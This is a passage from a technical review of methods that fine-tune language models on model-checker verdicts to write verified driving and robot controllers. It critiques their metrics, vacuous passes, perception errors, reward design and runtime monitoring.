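The gap is purely relative, so quite different models can have the same loss. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30.

| After training | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −38 | −33 | 2 − (−3) = 5 |
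| Case 2 | −41 | −36 | −1 − (−6) = 5 |

In both cases the rejected answer is still about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. In case 2 the preferred answer has even become less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to other answers, which the checker may never have tested. Yang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one, and both cases would count as wrong by this measure.

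To save memory, fine-tuning trains a low-rank correction instead of all the parameters. A weight matrix W with d rows and d columns stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A (d × k) and B (k × d), whose product is added to W. For d = 4,096 and k = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The loss does not include the counterexample. The checker may have found the exact step at which a car turns into traffic, but the model receives only two answers and the information that one ranks higher. It has to learn from many such pairs what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

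### From 60 to 90 percent

Before fine-tuning, the controllers met about 60 percent of the requirements (9 of 15). After 200 epochs (passes through the training data), they met more than 90 percent. Yang and colleagues tested the model every 20 epochs, and the number of requirements met rose for both the training tasks and validation tasks outside the training data.

The validation tasks are new, but the 15 requirements are the same ones used to rank the training answers. The rise shows that the model learned to meet these requirements on other driving tasks, but not that it would meet a requirement that wasn't used in training. Yang and colleagues expect some overfitting to the domain and its vocabulary, and argue that this overfitting gives stronger guarantees of meeting critical requirements. Their argument holds only if the 15 requirements include every critical one.

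Some of the gain may also come from wording. The fine-tuned answers name the propositions almost exactly ("observe the left turn light"), which leaves less room for mistakes when the model rewrites its steps in the fixed vocabulary. A controller loses the same points whether it fails because of a bad rewrite or a dangerous plan, and the paper does not separate the two causes. Translating a sample of the original answers by hand and checking them again could separate them.

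The training curves for loss, accuracy and log-ratio gap are averages over five runs. The runs lie close together, but this is weak evidence of reliability because they started from the same parameters and differed only in the order of the data. The length of training is also unclear, because the caption gives it in epochs but the axes are labelled in descent steps, and both go up to 200. Training for 200 epochs on 3,000 pairs would show the model 600,000 pairs, counting repeats, which is far more than 200 steps would with any ordinary batch size.

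Yang and colleagues then ran controllers from before and after fine-tuning in CARLA, a driving simulator, and recorded the propositions and actions at each step. They report that, for each of the first five requirements, the share of recordings that satisfied it was higher after fine-tuning. They conclude that simulation gives feedback consistent with model checking and can replace it where no environment model exists.

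The agreement is only in direction, and the paper does not give the number of recordings. The choice of requirements is a bigger problem, because the controller that always stops meets all five. The requirements that force the car to move come later in the list. So the chart can't show whether a car drives more safely or just drives less.

### What a count rewards

All 15 requirements weigh the same in the ranking. Consider two controllers at a junction whose light keeps changing:

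- One goes straight on whenever the light is green, even with a pedestrian in front, and otherwise stops. It fails only requirement 14 and scores 14.
- The other never moves. It fails requirements 7 and 10 and scores 13.

If both came from answers to the same prompt, DPO-AF would train Llama 2 towards the one that hits the pedestrian. This unintended priority results from having two formulas about moving off at green and only one about pedestrians in front of the car. A requirement's weight is proportional to the number of formulas that express it.

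Behavior that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score. If the list doesn't cover cyclists, two answers that differ only in how they treat cyclists tie and form no pair. The model can therefore lose a careful habit during training without any change in its score, and it will tend to lose the habit if the habit lowers the score on something that is listed.

The left-turn example in the 2023 paper shows how this can happen. Llama 2's original plan, which waits for the left-turn arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear, fails requirement 12 (no left turn without the arrow while a car is coming). Yang and colleagues do not print the counterexample, but this run fits:

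| Step | Arrow | Oncoming car | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | no | q0 | approach traffic light |
| 1 | green | no | q1 | none |
| 2 | green | no | q2 | none |
| 3 | not green | yes | q3 | turn left |

The controller reads the arrow at step 1 and the traffic at step 2, and acts on both at step 3. The run also breaks requirement 2, so this one fault lowers the score by two points.

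Either of two easy changes would repair the plan. It can check the arrow and the traffic again at the moment of turning, or it can drop the wait for traffic and turn as soon as the arrow is green, which is the version the fine-tuned model wrote. According to the paper, both would score 15, so DPO would have no pair from which to learn that the first is more careful.

Under GLM2FSA's rules, every step between a reading and the action that depends on it gives the environment time to change. Deleting steps is an easy way to remove that delay, so fine-tuning on the checker's verdicts may favor shorter plans, even when a deleted step contained a useful check. Both fine-tuned plans in the paper are shorter than the originals, with three steps instead of four for the left turn and three instead of five for the right turn. Two examples can't establish a trend, and the paper gives no average length.

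### Does the new left turn pass?

Requirement 9 forbids turning left or right while a car is coming from the left. The fine-tuned plan has no check for such a car. The vehicle drives up to the junction, checks the arrow, and turns if it is green and stops otherwise.

Yang and colleagues report that it passes all 15 requirements. Whether it passes number 9 depends on the environment model. Their model of the left-turn junction has three states:

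- the arrow is green;
- the arrow is not green;
- the arrow is not green, and there is an oncoming car or a pedestrian on the left.

No state contains a car from the left, so requirement 9 passes vacuously. In the combined model of all the scenes, the result depends on how the scenes were joined. The plan passes if they were placed side by side, because a green arrow and a car from the left still never occur together, but it fails if propositions from different scenes can combine.

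The model also leaves out the case where a pedestrian is on the left while the arrow is on, which is the only time the controller turns. None of the 15 requirements forbids turning left into a pedestrian, and the model never produces that situation, so adding G(pedestrian at left → ¬turn left) would not expose the problem. An engineer would have to correct both the list of requirements and the model.

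The NuSMV file printed for this plan has the same free traffic and one-step delay as the right-turn file. Two steps then break three requirements (this run comes from working through the listing by hand):

| Step | Arrow | Oncoming car | Car from left | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | no | no | stop |
| 1 | not green | yes | yes | turn left |

The violations of requirements 2 and 12 come from the delay and disappear if the action belongs to the same step as the reading. The violation of requirement 9 remains whatever the timing, because the controller doesn't read the variable. One of the sample requirements in the file refers to `left_turn_light`, a variable the module never declares, so NuSMV would reject the file as printed.

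The file for the original plan is stricter than its text. It allows a left turn only if the arrow is green, no car is coming from the left, the right or ahead, and no pedestrian is on either side. With same-step timing and free traffic, this version would meet requirements 2, 9 and 12, while the fine-tuned one would fail requirement 9, which would reverse the preference on those three requirements. The label in the training data depends on which translation of the plan and which model of the junction the checker receives.

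### Training only on programs that pass

Yang and colleagues replaced the ranking with a filter in their 2024 work on robot programs. GPT-4o-mini writes several programs for each task, Exe2FSA converts them into automata, and the checker tests the automata. A program that meets every requirement becomes a training example, paired with its task description. Ordinary supervised training on these examples then raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the programs.

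The filter does not trade one requirement against another, so it rejects a program that drives at pedestrians however well the program does otherwise. It also discards many samples, because a program that fails one requirement contributes as little as one that fails all of them, and a task with no passing samples contributes nothing. Every passing program counts as a correct answer, but the requirements only forbid actions, so a program that does nothing could enter the training data as a correct answer.

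They trained on 100 examples for up to 400 epochs and tested the model after 130, 230 and 350 epochs. They report that training took under five minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor. This is puzzling, because OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4o-mini for customers to run on their own hardware.

The paper gives two different figures for the improvement:

| Figure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| "over 50 percent" | new driving tasks for the outdoor robot used in training |
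| 30 percent on average | tasks for an indoor robot and a robot dog |

The abstract gives only the 30 percent figure and omits that it comes from robots the model was not trained on. It is unclear whether either figure is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On the driving tasks, the final share is close to 100 percent, so the starting share would be about 67 percent if the 50 percent increase is relative, and about 50 percent if it is in percentage points.

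The evidence from other robots is limited to two tasks with 20 programs each, so a single program changes a task's result by five percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the fourth requirement, the indoor robot's rule about asking for help, was used in training. The text lists three requirements for training and uses the fourth as a test, but a figure caption includes the fourth among those used in training. The text is more plausible because training used driving tasks for the outdoor robot, which has no function for asking questions or finding backpacks. If the caption is right, only the robot dog's task tests whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar requirements.

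On the driving tasks, a single example in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when no such example is available, but their procedure produces examples, since an engineer can paste any program that passes the checker into the prompt. Fine-tuning might still help when the prompt needs to be short or when one example does not fit all tasks.

### RepV: learning when to trust a language model's judgement

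Both procedures need every rule as a temporal-logic formula. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, try to check plans against rules in plain English, such as "Let pedestrians pass first". They use formulas to train the system, and new rules then need none. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, the planner, writes a robot program.
2. OpenAI's o1-mini, the interpreter, decides whether the program obeys the English rule and explains why.
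3. An embedding model turns the program and the explanation into 1,536 numbers, and a small network with 197,000 parameters reduces them to ten.
4. A linear boundary in this ten-dimensional space separates the cases in which the interpreter probably agrees with the model checker from those in which it probably doesn't.

If RepV predicts agreement, it keeps the interpreter's verdict. Otherwise, it reverses it.

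The paper calls a plan "safe" when the interpreter and the checker agree, whatever they agree on:

| Model checker | Interpreter | Label in RepV |
|---|---|---|
| obeys the rule | obeys the rule | safe |
| breaks the rule | breaks the rule | safe |
| breaks the rule | obeys the rule | unsafe |
| obeys the rule | breaks the rule | unsafe |

A plan that drives into pedestrians therefore counts as "safe" if o1-mini recognises that the plan drives into them. Yang and colleagues note that this differs from everyday usage, but the term is still easy to misread, especially in the phrase "safety-separable latent space".

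In one RepV example, the interpreter labelled a program for crossing a junction as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The program's point was 1.10 from the centre of the "unsafe" cluster and 1.25 from the centre of the "safe" one. RepV classified the interpreter's verdict as wrong, with a probability of 97.1 percent, and the model checker confirmed that the program met the corresponding formula.

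The paper calls that probability a probabilistic guarantee. It comes from a calibration set of 400 further cases with known verdicts. If the new point lies at distance d from the nearest cluster centre, the guarantee is the probability that a case within distance d of that centre belongs to the cluster. The theorem derives it with Bayes' rule. The guarantee is an average over the whole region within distance d, but the new point lies on that region's edge. Suppose the region contains 100 calibration cases and 97 of them belong to the cluster, so the guarantee is 97 percent. If the three exceptions are all among the ten outermost cases, only 70 percent of the cases near the edge belong to the cluster.

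The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The robot dog and the drone fall outside this assumption because their functions and rules are different. For them, Yang and colleagues rely on observing that the points look similarly distributed. Fine-tuning causes the same problem because it changes the planner, and therefore the programs RepV has to judge. Recalibrating takes a fraction of a second, but someone has to supply cases with known verdicts.

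RepV judged at least 95 percent of cases correctly for simulated driving and the outdoor robot, and at least 90 percent for the robot dog and the drone. Each test combined 40 programs with five rules. RepV was up to 15 percent more accurate than a language model asked directly, but that model was GPT-4.1-nano, while RepV's interpreter was o1-mini. Without a test of o1-mini alone, we can't tell how much the small network contributed.

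The driving test rules also differ from the training rules only in wording. The 15 training rules express each of five formulas in three ways, and the 15 test rules rephrase the same five formulas. When a formula exists, the model checker takes less than 0.1 seconds per program and RepV takes about 2.5 seconds, so RepV saves the work of writing formulas but doesn't save computing time.

The labels are only as good as the five formulas. "Do not remain stopped if the road is clear" corresponds to F ¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ red light) → X publish velocity. If F applies to the whole implication, as G does in the other formulas, the implication only has to hold at one moment. A robot could then pass by moving once, even if it later stood still forever on a clear road. An interpreter that correctly marked this as a violation would disagree with the checker, and the network would learn to treat that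 interpreter's output as unreliable.

### Selecting training data by confidence

Yang and colleagues also used the guarantee to choose training data for the planner. One method trains the planner directly on programs that obey the rule with a guarantee of at least 80 percent. Another uses DPO on pairs of programs, preferring the one with the higher guarantee of obeying the rule. The formula for the first method's training set omits the condition that programs must obey the rule. Taken literally, it would admit programs that certainly break the rule, because the guarantee measures confidence in the verdict, whether the program passes or fails. The description of the experiment includes the condition, so the omission is probably a notation error.

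| Training data | Examples | Steps until results settled | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 400 | 1,000 | 17.0 |
| Interpreter's own confidence at least 80% | 150 | 270 | 74.4 |
| RepV's guarantee at least 80% | 150 | 175 | 8.4 |
| DPO pairs ranked by RepV | 200 | 120 | 50.7 |

Both RepV versions produced rule-abiding programs 10 to 20 percent more often than the other two in a test with 160 samples across four kinds of robot. The step counts support the claim of faster training. The times in minutes are not a reliable measure of training speed, because two runs with the same number of steps and similar amounts of text took 8 and 74 minutes, which suggests that the times include waiting for a shared service.

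The comparison omits the obvious alternative of filtering the programs with the model checker itself, as the group had done a year earlier. The group could have done this for driving, because it already had the formulas and used them to label the data and score the results. If direct filtering did as well, RepV would be worthwhile only for rules that nobody has formalised.

### Newer models and reinforcement learning

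No independent replication of the 2023 result on a newer model seems to exist yet. The closest is a rerun by an overlapping team in *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which used the ranking method as a baseline for a system that improves prompts instead of parameters. GPT-4o wrote plans directly as NuSMV files, and the score was the share of 15 requirements met, again with equal weights.

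| Method | Score on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ranked plans | 0.978 |
| Optimised prompt with examples | 0.950 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.860 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.800 |
| Requirements pasted into the prompt | 0.013 |

Fine-tuning scored highest, but an optimised prompt with examples came close, much as in the 2024 experiment. The score of 0.013 in the last row means that plans met on average 0.2 of the 15 requirements. A car that never moves meets 12, so bad driving can hardly explain the result. Most likely, NuSMV could not read the files, and every requirement counted as failed. If so, much of the gain from examples and fine-tuning would come from learning to write valid files.

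Work from 2026 increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new plans during training and receives a reward for each. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, trained Qwen3 and Llama models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to write plans for problems in PDDL, a standard language for planning tasks. A verifier sorts every plan into one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Reward |
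|---|---|
| The plan is not in a readable format | −1 |
| An action is impossible when its turn comes | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| The plan breaks a safety constraint | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| The plan is safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| The plan succeeds | 1 |

Within each range, plans that get closer to the goal score higher. Unlike a count, this scale always ranks a safe failure above a dangerous one, so the stationary car would score higher than the one that hits a pedestrian.

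Xu and colleagues also exclude constraints that make no difference, which is in effect a vacuity check on the training data. They keep a training problem only if the added constraint rules out the plan a conventional planner had found but leaves another valid plan. The trained models solved 70.5 to 76.0 percent of the test problems.

Ranking by severity can still reward plans that make no progress. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares four plans for the same problem. It subtracts their average reward from each plan's reward and divides by the standard deviation to determine how strongly to reinforce that plan. Suppose three plans break a safety constraint and receive −0.5 each, while the fourth is safe but makes no progress and receives −0.2. The average is −0.425 and the standard deviation 0.13, so the fourth plan's value is about 1.7. In another group,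 with rewards of 1, −0.2, −0.5 and −1, the successful plan's value is only 1.6. Training can therefore reinforce a safe plan that makes no progress as strongly as a successful one, at least while successes are rare. The curriculum in SLoSa, which starts with short problems, should make groups with no successful plan less common.

These plans are fixed sequences of actions, so the verifier checks one run instead of all the runs of an automaton. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limit. It uses DPO on pairs ranked with the help of a planner and reports substantial gains in producing problem descriptions that a planner can solve. No one appears to have tried reinforcement learning with a model checker's verdicts on task automata yet.

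Related work suggests that training can use more of the checker's output than the verdict. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and to repair them over several turns. The model sees the verifier's feedback between turns, so training can reward good use of it. Total reward rose, but the multi-turn setup also used a 30-billion-parameter model instead of the 7-billion-parameter one used for single-turn training, as well as a different reward and infrastructure. According to the paper, the gain should therefore not be credited to the feedback alone. The same method could be applied to task automata, with the model checker's counterexample as the feedback between turns.

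## Running a checked automaton on a robot

The model checker's input lists which propositions are true in each state of the environment. A robot has to work out which are true from its sensors, and its actions take time and can fail. A plan that passed the check can therefore still break a requirement when the robot runs it.

### One control cycle

In their paper on multimodal models, Yang and colleagues connect a controller to a camera with a method called Automata2Env. It relies on Grounded-SAM, a vision-language model that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and returns a confidence score. One cycle has five steps:

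1. The camera takes a picture.
2. Grounded-SAM scores every proposition in the controller, such as "traffic light is green".
3. A program converts the scores into truth values. Above 0.45 the proposition is true, below 0.2 it is false, and in between it is "uncertain".
4. The controller takes a transition whose condition is true. If its reading is uncertain, it stays where it is and does nothing.
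5. The robot carries out the action, and the cycle starts again.

In a test of the road-crossing controller on pictures of a real crossing, Grounded-SAM mistook a red light for a green one with a confidence of 0.4. A single cutoff at 0.3 would have sent the pedestrian across on red. With two thresholds, the result counted as "uncertain", so the controller waited for the next picture.

The robot programs from 2024 follow the same cycle, but their sensing functions have no "uncertain" value.

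### Three robots

Yang and colleagues used two Jackals, which are small wheeled robots, and a Spot robot dog.

| Robot | Task | Fault in the rejected plan | Plans run on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, outdoors | turn right at a junction | stops for one pedestrian, then drives at the next | rejected and accepted |
| Jackal, indoors | fetch a backpack from the lounge | asks for help after the backpack has gone | accepted |
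| Spot | find a target and signal | no single plan described | none described |

The rejected plan for the outdoor Jackal has the same fault as the two-line `if` program used to explain Exe2FSA. In the counterexample, another pedestrian arrives after the robot stops. When the researchers ran this plan anyway, the robot drove with a pedestrian in view, which shows that the failure in the counterexample can happen outside the model. The accepted plan ran safely, as did a longer drive made up of several accepted plans, but a single safe run of each gives little information about rare failures.

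The indoor robot asks people to put the backpack on it. In the counterexample, someone answers "no" and takes the backpack away, and the robot then asks the next person for a backpack that is no longer there. Yang and colleagues argue that experiments would be unlikely to catch this case. This failure is much less serious than driving at a pedestrian, but the checker reports both only as violations.

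The only evidence for Spot is the pass rates of the programs GPT-4o-mini generated before and after fine-tuning. These rates don't measure how well the robot recognises a target.

### How often the propositions are right

Yang and colleagues chose the two thresholds by running Grounded-SAM on Argoverse, a dataset of driving scenes. When the model labeled a proposition true, the label was correct 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent for propositions it labeled false.

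The accuracy figure for "false" depends on how common the object is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, and a vision model misses half of them but never reports one who isn't there. It answers "no pedestrian" for 975 images and is right about 950 of them, or 97.4 percent. At a busy crossing where 500 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, the same model would be right for 500 of its 750 "no pedestrian" answers, or 67 percent. A robot's designer needs to know what share of pedestrians the model misses, and a model whose "false" answers are 97.5 percent accurate could still miss half of them.

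Yang and colleagues assume that the validation images come from the same distribution as the images the robot will see. But they also use the 97.5 percent figure for a robot arm that removes red blocks from a table, although driving scenes don't represent what the arm will see. The arm's requirement also appears to be missing its brackets. As printed, ¬place ∧ yellow requires the block to be yellow, but according to the text, the arm must never remove a yellow block, which is G ¬(place ∧ yellow).

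Their guarantee for a whole run multiplies the accuracies. If the controller passes the check on the assumption that every definite reading is right, and a run needs at most N such readings, the requirement holds with probability at least

min(p_true, p_false)ᴺ

where p_true and p_false are the two accuracies. For the five readings in the road-crossing example, this gives 0.975⁵, or about 88 percent. The bound falls quickly in longer tasks. If each of 20 independent observations is right 95 percent of the time, all of them are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A robot that reads two propositions ten times a second makes 20 observations in one second.

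The 36 percent is the chance that every reading is correct, not the chance of a safe run, because many errors are harmless. For example, a robot that detects a pedestrian who isn't there just stops, and a wrong reading of the light has no effect in a state that doesn't use it.

Real errors aren't independent either. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show the same shadows, the same low sun and the same parked van hiding a child. In an extreme case, the camera's readings are all correct in 95 percent of scenes and all wrong in the rest. All 20 observations are then right 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent if errors were independent, but checking the same scene again never helps. The chance of missing a pedestrian three times in a row is 1 in 20, instead of about 1 in 8,000 with independent errors.

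### From simulation to the road

In 2023, Yang and colleagues argued that a controller's guarantee carries over from a simulator to real traffic:

1. The controller bases its decisions only on what it sees.
2. If the vision model performs equally well in simulation and reality, the controller behaves consistently in both.
3. A controller that meets the critical requirements in simulation therefore also meets them in reality.

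As evidence, they ran Grounded-SAM on images from the CARLA simulator and on NuImage, a set of real driving images. Its accuracy at each confidence level was about the same on both. From this test, which did not involve driving a car on a road, they concluded that they could transfer the controllers to real vehicles with the same degree of formal guarantee.

A vision model that is equally accurate in CARLA and on the road can still make errors. If it misses one car in twenty in both, the two settings are equally dangerous. The model checker's proof assumes that the controller receives the correct value of every proposition in the environment model. It therefore doesn't cover a controller that receives "no car from left" when a car is coming, even if the environment model contains every change that traffic can make.

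The propositions recorded in the CARLA runs came from the simulator's own information about the scene, so they were correct. The controllers met the requirements under those conditions, but the runs don't test what happens when the vision model supplies the propositions.

A model can have the same accuracy at each confidence level in simulation and on the road but differ in overall accuracy. Suppose that in both settings it is right 98 percent of the time when it is confident and 70 percent when it isn't. If it is confident about 90 percent of the simulated images but only half of the real ones, its overall accuracy is 95.2 percent in simulation and 84 percent on the road. It may also make different kinds of mistakes, for instance on distant parked cars in one setting and on approaching cars in the other.

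If the vision model made each kind of mistake as often on the road as in simulation under the same conditions, and the vehicle and traffic also behaved the same way in both, violations would be as frequent on the road as in a simulation that used the vision model. Someone would still have to measure that failure rate, and it would not prove that violations never happen.

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested transfer more directly. They fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text, only on simulated scenes. Its plans for 50 real scenes met the requirements with a probability of over 95 percent. This is better evidence of transfer, but for writing plans rather than driving. The check here also depends on the camera, because the first state of each automaton is labelled with the objects extracted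 from the image. If the extraction misses a pedestrian, the check won't account for that pedestrian.

### Actions, timing and meaning

Even with perfect sensors, a pass depends on further assumptions. One, which Yang and colleagues stated explicitly in 2023, is that actions succeed. *Verify2Act* (2026) tests this assumption separately from the quality of the plan, using a robot arm and coloured blocks. It reports how many of the executed plans would have reached the goal if every skill had worked, how many individual skills worked, and how many tasks succeeded. The distinction matters because small failure rates compound over a plan. If a correct plan needs four skills and each works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds in about 66 percent of attempts.

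The check also assumes that nothing important changes between sensing and acting. In the automaton for the outdoor Jackal, a call to `velocity_publisher()` is one step, however long the robot keeps moving. If a call makes the robot drive for three seconds at one metre per second, it covers three metres before the program reads the sensor again. The checked run doesn't include a pedestrian who steps out during that time.

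The propositions must also match what the person who wrote the requirement meant. The indoor robot's task is to bring "my backpack", but `is_in_room("backpack")` would presumably return true for anyone's backpack. A person who writes "pedestrian" probably means to include wheelchair users and exclude figures on posters, but a vision model may miss the wheelchair users and count the figures. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that even "the gripper is holding the object" needs its own detector, and that each new concept may need another.

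### Waiting, looking again and holding back

The "uncertain" value is the simplest remedy, but it can stop a robot from finishing its task. If every picture of the traffic light is uncertain, the controller waits forever, so it now fails any requirement to reach a goal unless the designer adds the assumption that definite readings keep coming. Waiting can also be unsafe, since a pedestrian who stops halfway across the road is in more danger than one who hesitates at the kerb. The thresholds also don't catch wrong readings made with high confidence.

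Bhatt and colleagues have the robot look again, by turning the camera, switching to another one or waiting briefly, until a calibrated score passes 0.7. To calculate the score, they first ran the vision model on about 3,000 objects in 542 simulated images and recorded how much confidence it gave to wrong labels. For a new object, they subtract the confidence of the runner-up label from 1, and the score is the share of recorded values below the result. If the runner-up label has a confidence of 0.15, for example, the score is the share of recorded values below 0.85. They call it an uncertainty score, although a higher score means less uncertainty.

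They interpret the score as a lower bound on the probability that the label is right. Conformal prediction, the underlying theory, gives such a bound for an error level chosen before seeing the image, but here the level comes from the image. Looking again raised the average score over the 50 real scenes from 0.842 to 0.936. Discarding low-scoring pictures inevitably raises the average, so the increase doesn't measure how many more objects the robot recognised.

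A similar score is used to decide whether to carry out a plan. Four of the 50 plans broke a requirement, all four scored below 0.7, and withholding them cut violations from 8 percent to zero. A threshold that blocked every plan would also cut violations to zero, so the share of sound plans that get through matters too. The sample is also small. Even if all 46 other plans ran without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 6 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence).

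Such a filter works only if the robot has something safe to do when no plan qualifies. In *Verify2Act*, a learned critic judges each plan, but when the robot runs out of replanning attempts, it carries out the last plan even if the critic rejected it. In one configuration, the critic had approved only 61.8 percent of the executed plans.

### Putting sensor errors into the check

An engineer can also model the sensor's errors by giving the environment model two propositions, "pedestrian" for an actual pedestrian and "pedestrian seen" for the sensor's report. The controller acts on "pedestrian seen", but the requirement is about "pedestrian". If the model lets the sensor be wrong at any time, only controllers that never drive are certain to pass, so the engineer has to limit the errors the model allows.

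If the sensor never misses a pedestrian twice in a row and the robot drives only after two clear readings, the robot still fails G(pedestrian → X ¬drive), because a pedestrian can step out just after a correct clear reading and the sensor can miss them once. The robot does satisfy the weaker specification G(pedestrian ∧ X pedestrian → X X ¬drive), which protects only pedestrians who have been there for two readings.

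Probabilistic model checking replaces such limits with probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian is in front of the robot and leaves with probability one half after each reading, and the sensor misses 5 percent of pedestrians. If the robot drives after a single clear reading, the probability x that it drives at the pedestrian satisfies

x = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × x

which gives x ≈ 9.5 percent. The same calculation for two clear readings in a row gives a much lower figure, but only if the errors are independent:

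| The robot drives after | Independent errors | Same pedestrian missed every time |
|---|---|---|
| one clear reading | 9.5% | 5% |
| two clear readings in a row | 0.24% | 2.5% |

The checker computes either column exactly. Only measurements on the robot's own camera can show which is closer to the truth.

PRISM and Storm are established tools for this kind of check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write environment models in PRISM's language from a robot's first observations and revise them when the checker finds a fault. The paper is a research agenda and has no robot results.

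### Monitoring the robot as it runs

A run-time monitor checks the robot's current run. For the outdoor Jackal, it would only have to store whether there was a pedestrian at the last step, and raise an alarm if there was one and the robot is driving now. It needs no environment model, so it can also catch violations in situations the modeller left out.

The monitor needs propositions, and Kapoor and colleagues evaluate them without a separate detector for each one. An engineer supplies reference pictures, for example of a gripper that is not holding the object. A pretrained vision model converts these and the current picture into vectors, and the proposition is true if the distance between them is below a threshold. In one of their examples, the gripper must stay empty and the threshold is 0.409. The distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raises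 an alarm at the fourth step, when the gripper has already closed on the object. A monitor meant to prevent violations has to react earlier, for instance when the distance gets close to the threshold.

The threshold can either balance missed events against false alarms or minimize missed events. In a simulated driving task, minimizing missed events raised recall for "the car has reached its goal" from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The safer setting depends on the proposition. Missing a pedestrian is worse than detecting one who isn't there, but for "the road is clear", a false positive is the worse error because it can cause a fatal crash.

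On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor had an average F1 score of 0.813, and it put the phases of the task in the right order in four of five recordings. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that judged the same pictures directly, scored 0.390. The version of Qwen2-VL tested has only two billion parameters and dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The test used recordings, so it didn't show whether an alarm would have come in time to stop a robot.

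If the monitor uses the same camera and vision model as the controller, it will usually miss any pedestrian the controller misses. An independent sensor, such as a laser scanner that detects any obstacle, is a better check. A monitor also can't detect violations of a progress requirement, which says that something must eventually happen, because every recorded run is finite.

### When the automaton supplies rewards

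If the checked automaton is a reward machine, the learner chooses the robot's actions, not the automaton. The learner follows a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) that it developed in training, and the model checker did not check this policy.

In the coffee task, a policy can go wrong even though the machine meets the requirement that no reward follows a broken decoration. Suppose there are two routes to the office, and each step reduces the final reward by 1 percent, a common way to train learners to finish in fewer steps.

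| Route | Steps | Chance of breaking a decoration | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 10 | 5% | 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 |
| long | 30 | 0% | 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 |

The best policy takes the short route and breaks a decoration in one delivery out of twenty. The machine is correct, and the learner has done what it was trained to do. A penalty for broken decorations could change which route it takes, but a policy that maximises an average will still take some risk if the gain is large enough.

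Real learners also do not reach the best policy. Delgrange notes that the theoretical guarantees of reinforcement learning no longer hold when it uses deep neural networks, and that learning directly from LTL objectives is intractable in general. Reward machines are easier to learn from, but they can grow too large to verify. In one of his examples, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

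To make a claim about the robot's behavior, an engineer has to check the trained policy together with a model of the environment, as with any other controller. Each further round of training changes the policy, so the engineer has to repeat the check even if the reward machine stays the same.

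## Judging a pass when a language model also wrote the requirements

A pass shows that an automaton agrees with its requirements. If a person wrote the requirements from a traffic code, a pass is good evidence that the automaton follows the code. The evidence is weaker if the same language model wrote both the automaton and the requirements, because the model may have misread the task the same way both times, and the automaton would then pass despite the error.

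### Who wrote what

A check depends on the automaton, the requirements, the environment model and the vocabulary. Each of these can come from a rulebook, a person, a second language model or the model that wrote the plan. Published systems combine the sources differently:

| System | Automaton | Requirements | Environment model | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM2FSA (2022) | GPT-3 | researchers | researchers, or a provider's instructions for the router | GPT-3 matched the phrases |
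| Driving plans (2023) | Llama 2 | researchers | researchers | researchers, but Llama 2 rewrote its steps to fit |
| Robot programs (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | researchers | permissive model | the robot's designer |
| PAT-Agent (2025) | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | the user in words, a language model as formulas | part of the automaton | o3-mini, with corrections by the user |
| Plan checks by Ramani and colleagues (2025) | GPT-5 or GPT-4o | the same model | part of the automaton | the same model |
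| RFC2TLA+ (2026) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | part of the automaton | GPT-5.1 |

In the Austin group's work up to 2024, people wrote the requirements, so a language model's misreading could affect the check only through the automaton or the vocabulary. Ramani and colleagues' system, as Newcomb and Ochoa describe it in their review, is the clearest case of a language model writing both the formal model of a plan and the LTL formula it is checked against. The plans came from a benchmark, so an error shared by the formal model and the formula would arise in translation.

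Requirements drawn from a rulebook are not necessarily independent of the automaton they check. In RFC2TLA+, GPT-5.1 derives both the state machines and the requirements from a public standard, so it can misread the same sentence for both. Writing the two in different notations does not make them independent either. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis with specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson call their independence "syntactic only". Much the same is true of an automaton and an LTL formula written by one language model.

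In RepV, Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" whenever the language model and the model checker agree about it, so here too, agreement does not mean the plan is good.

### Faults that a check can and cannot detect

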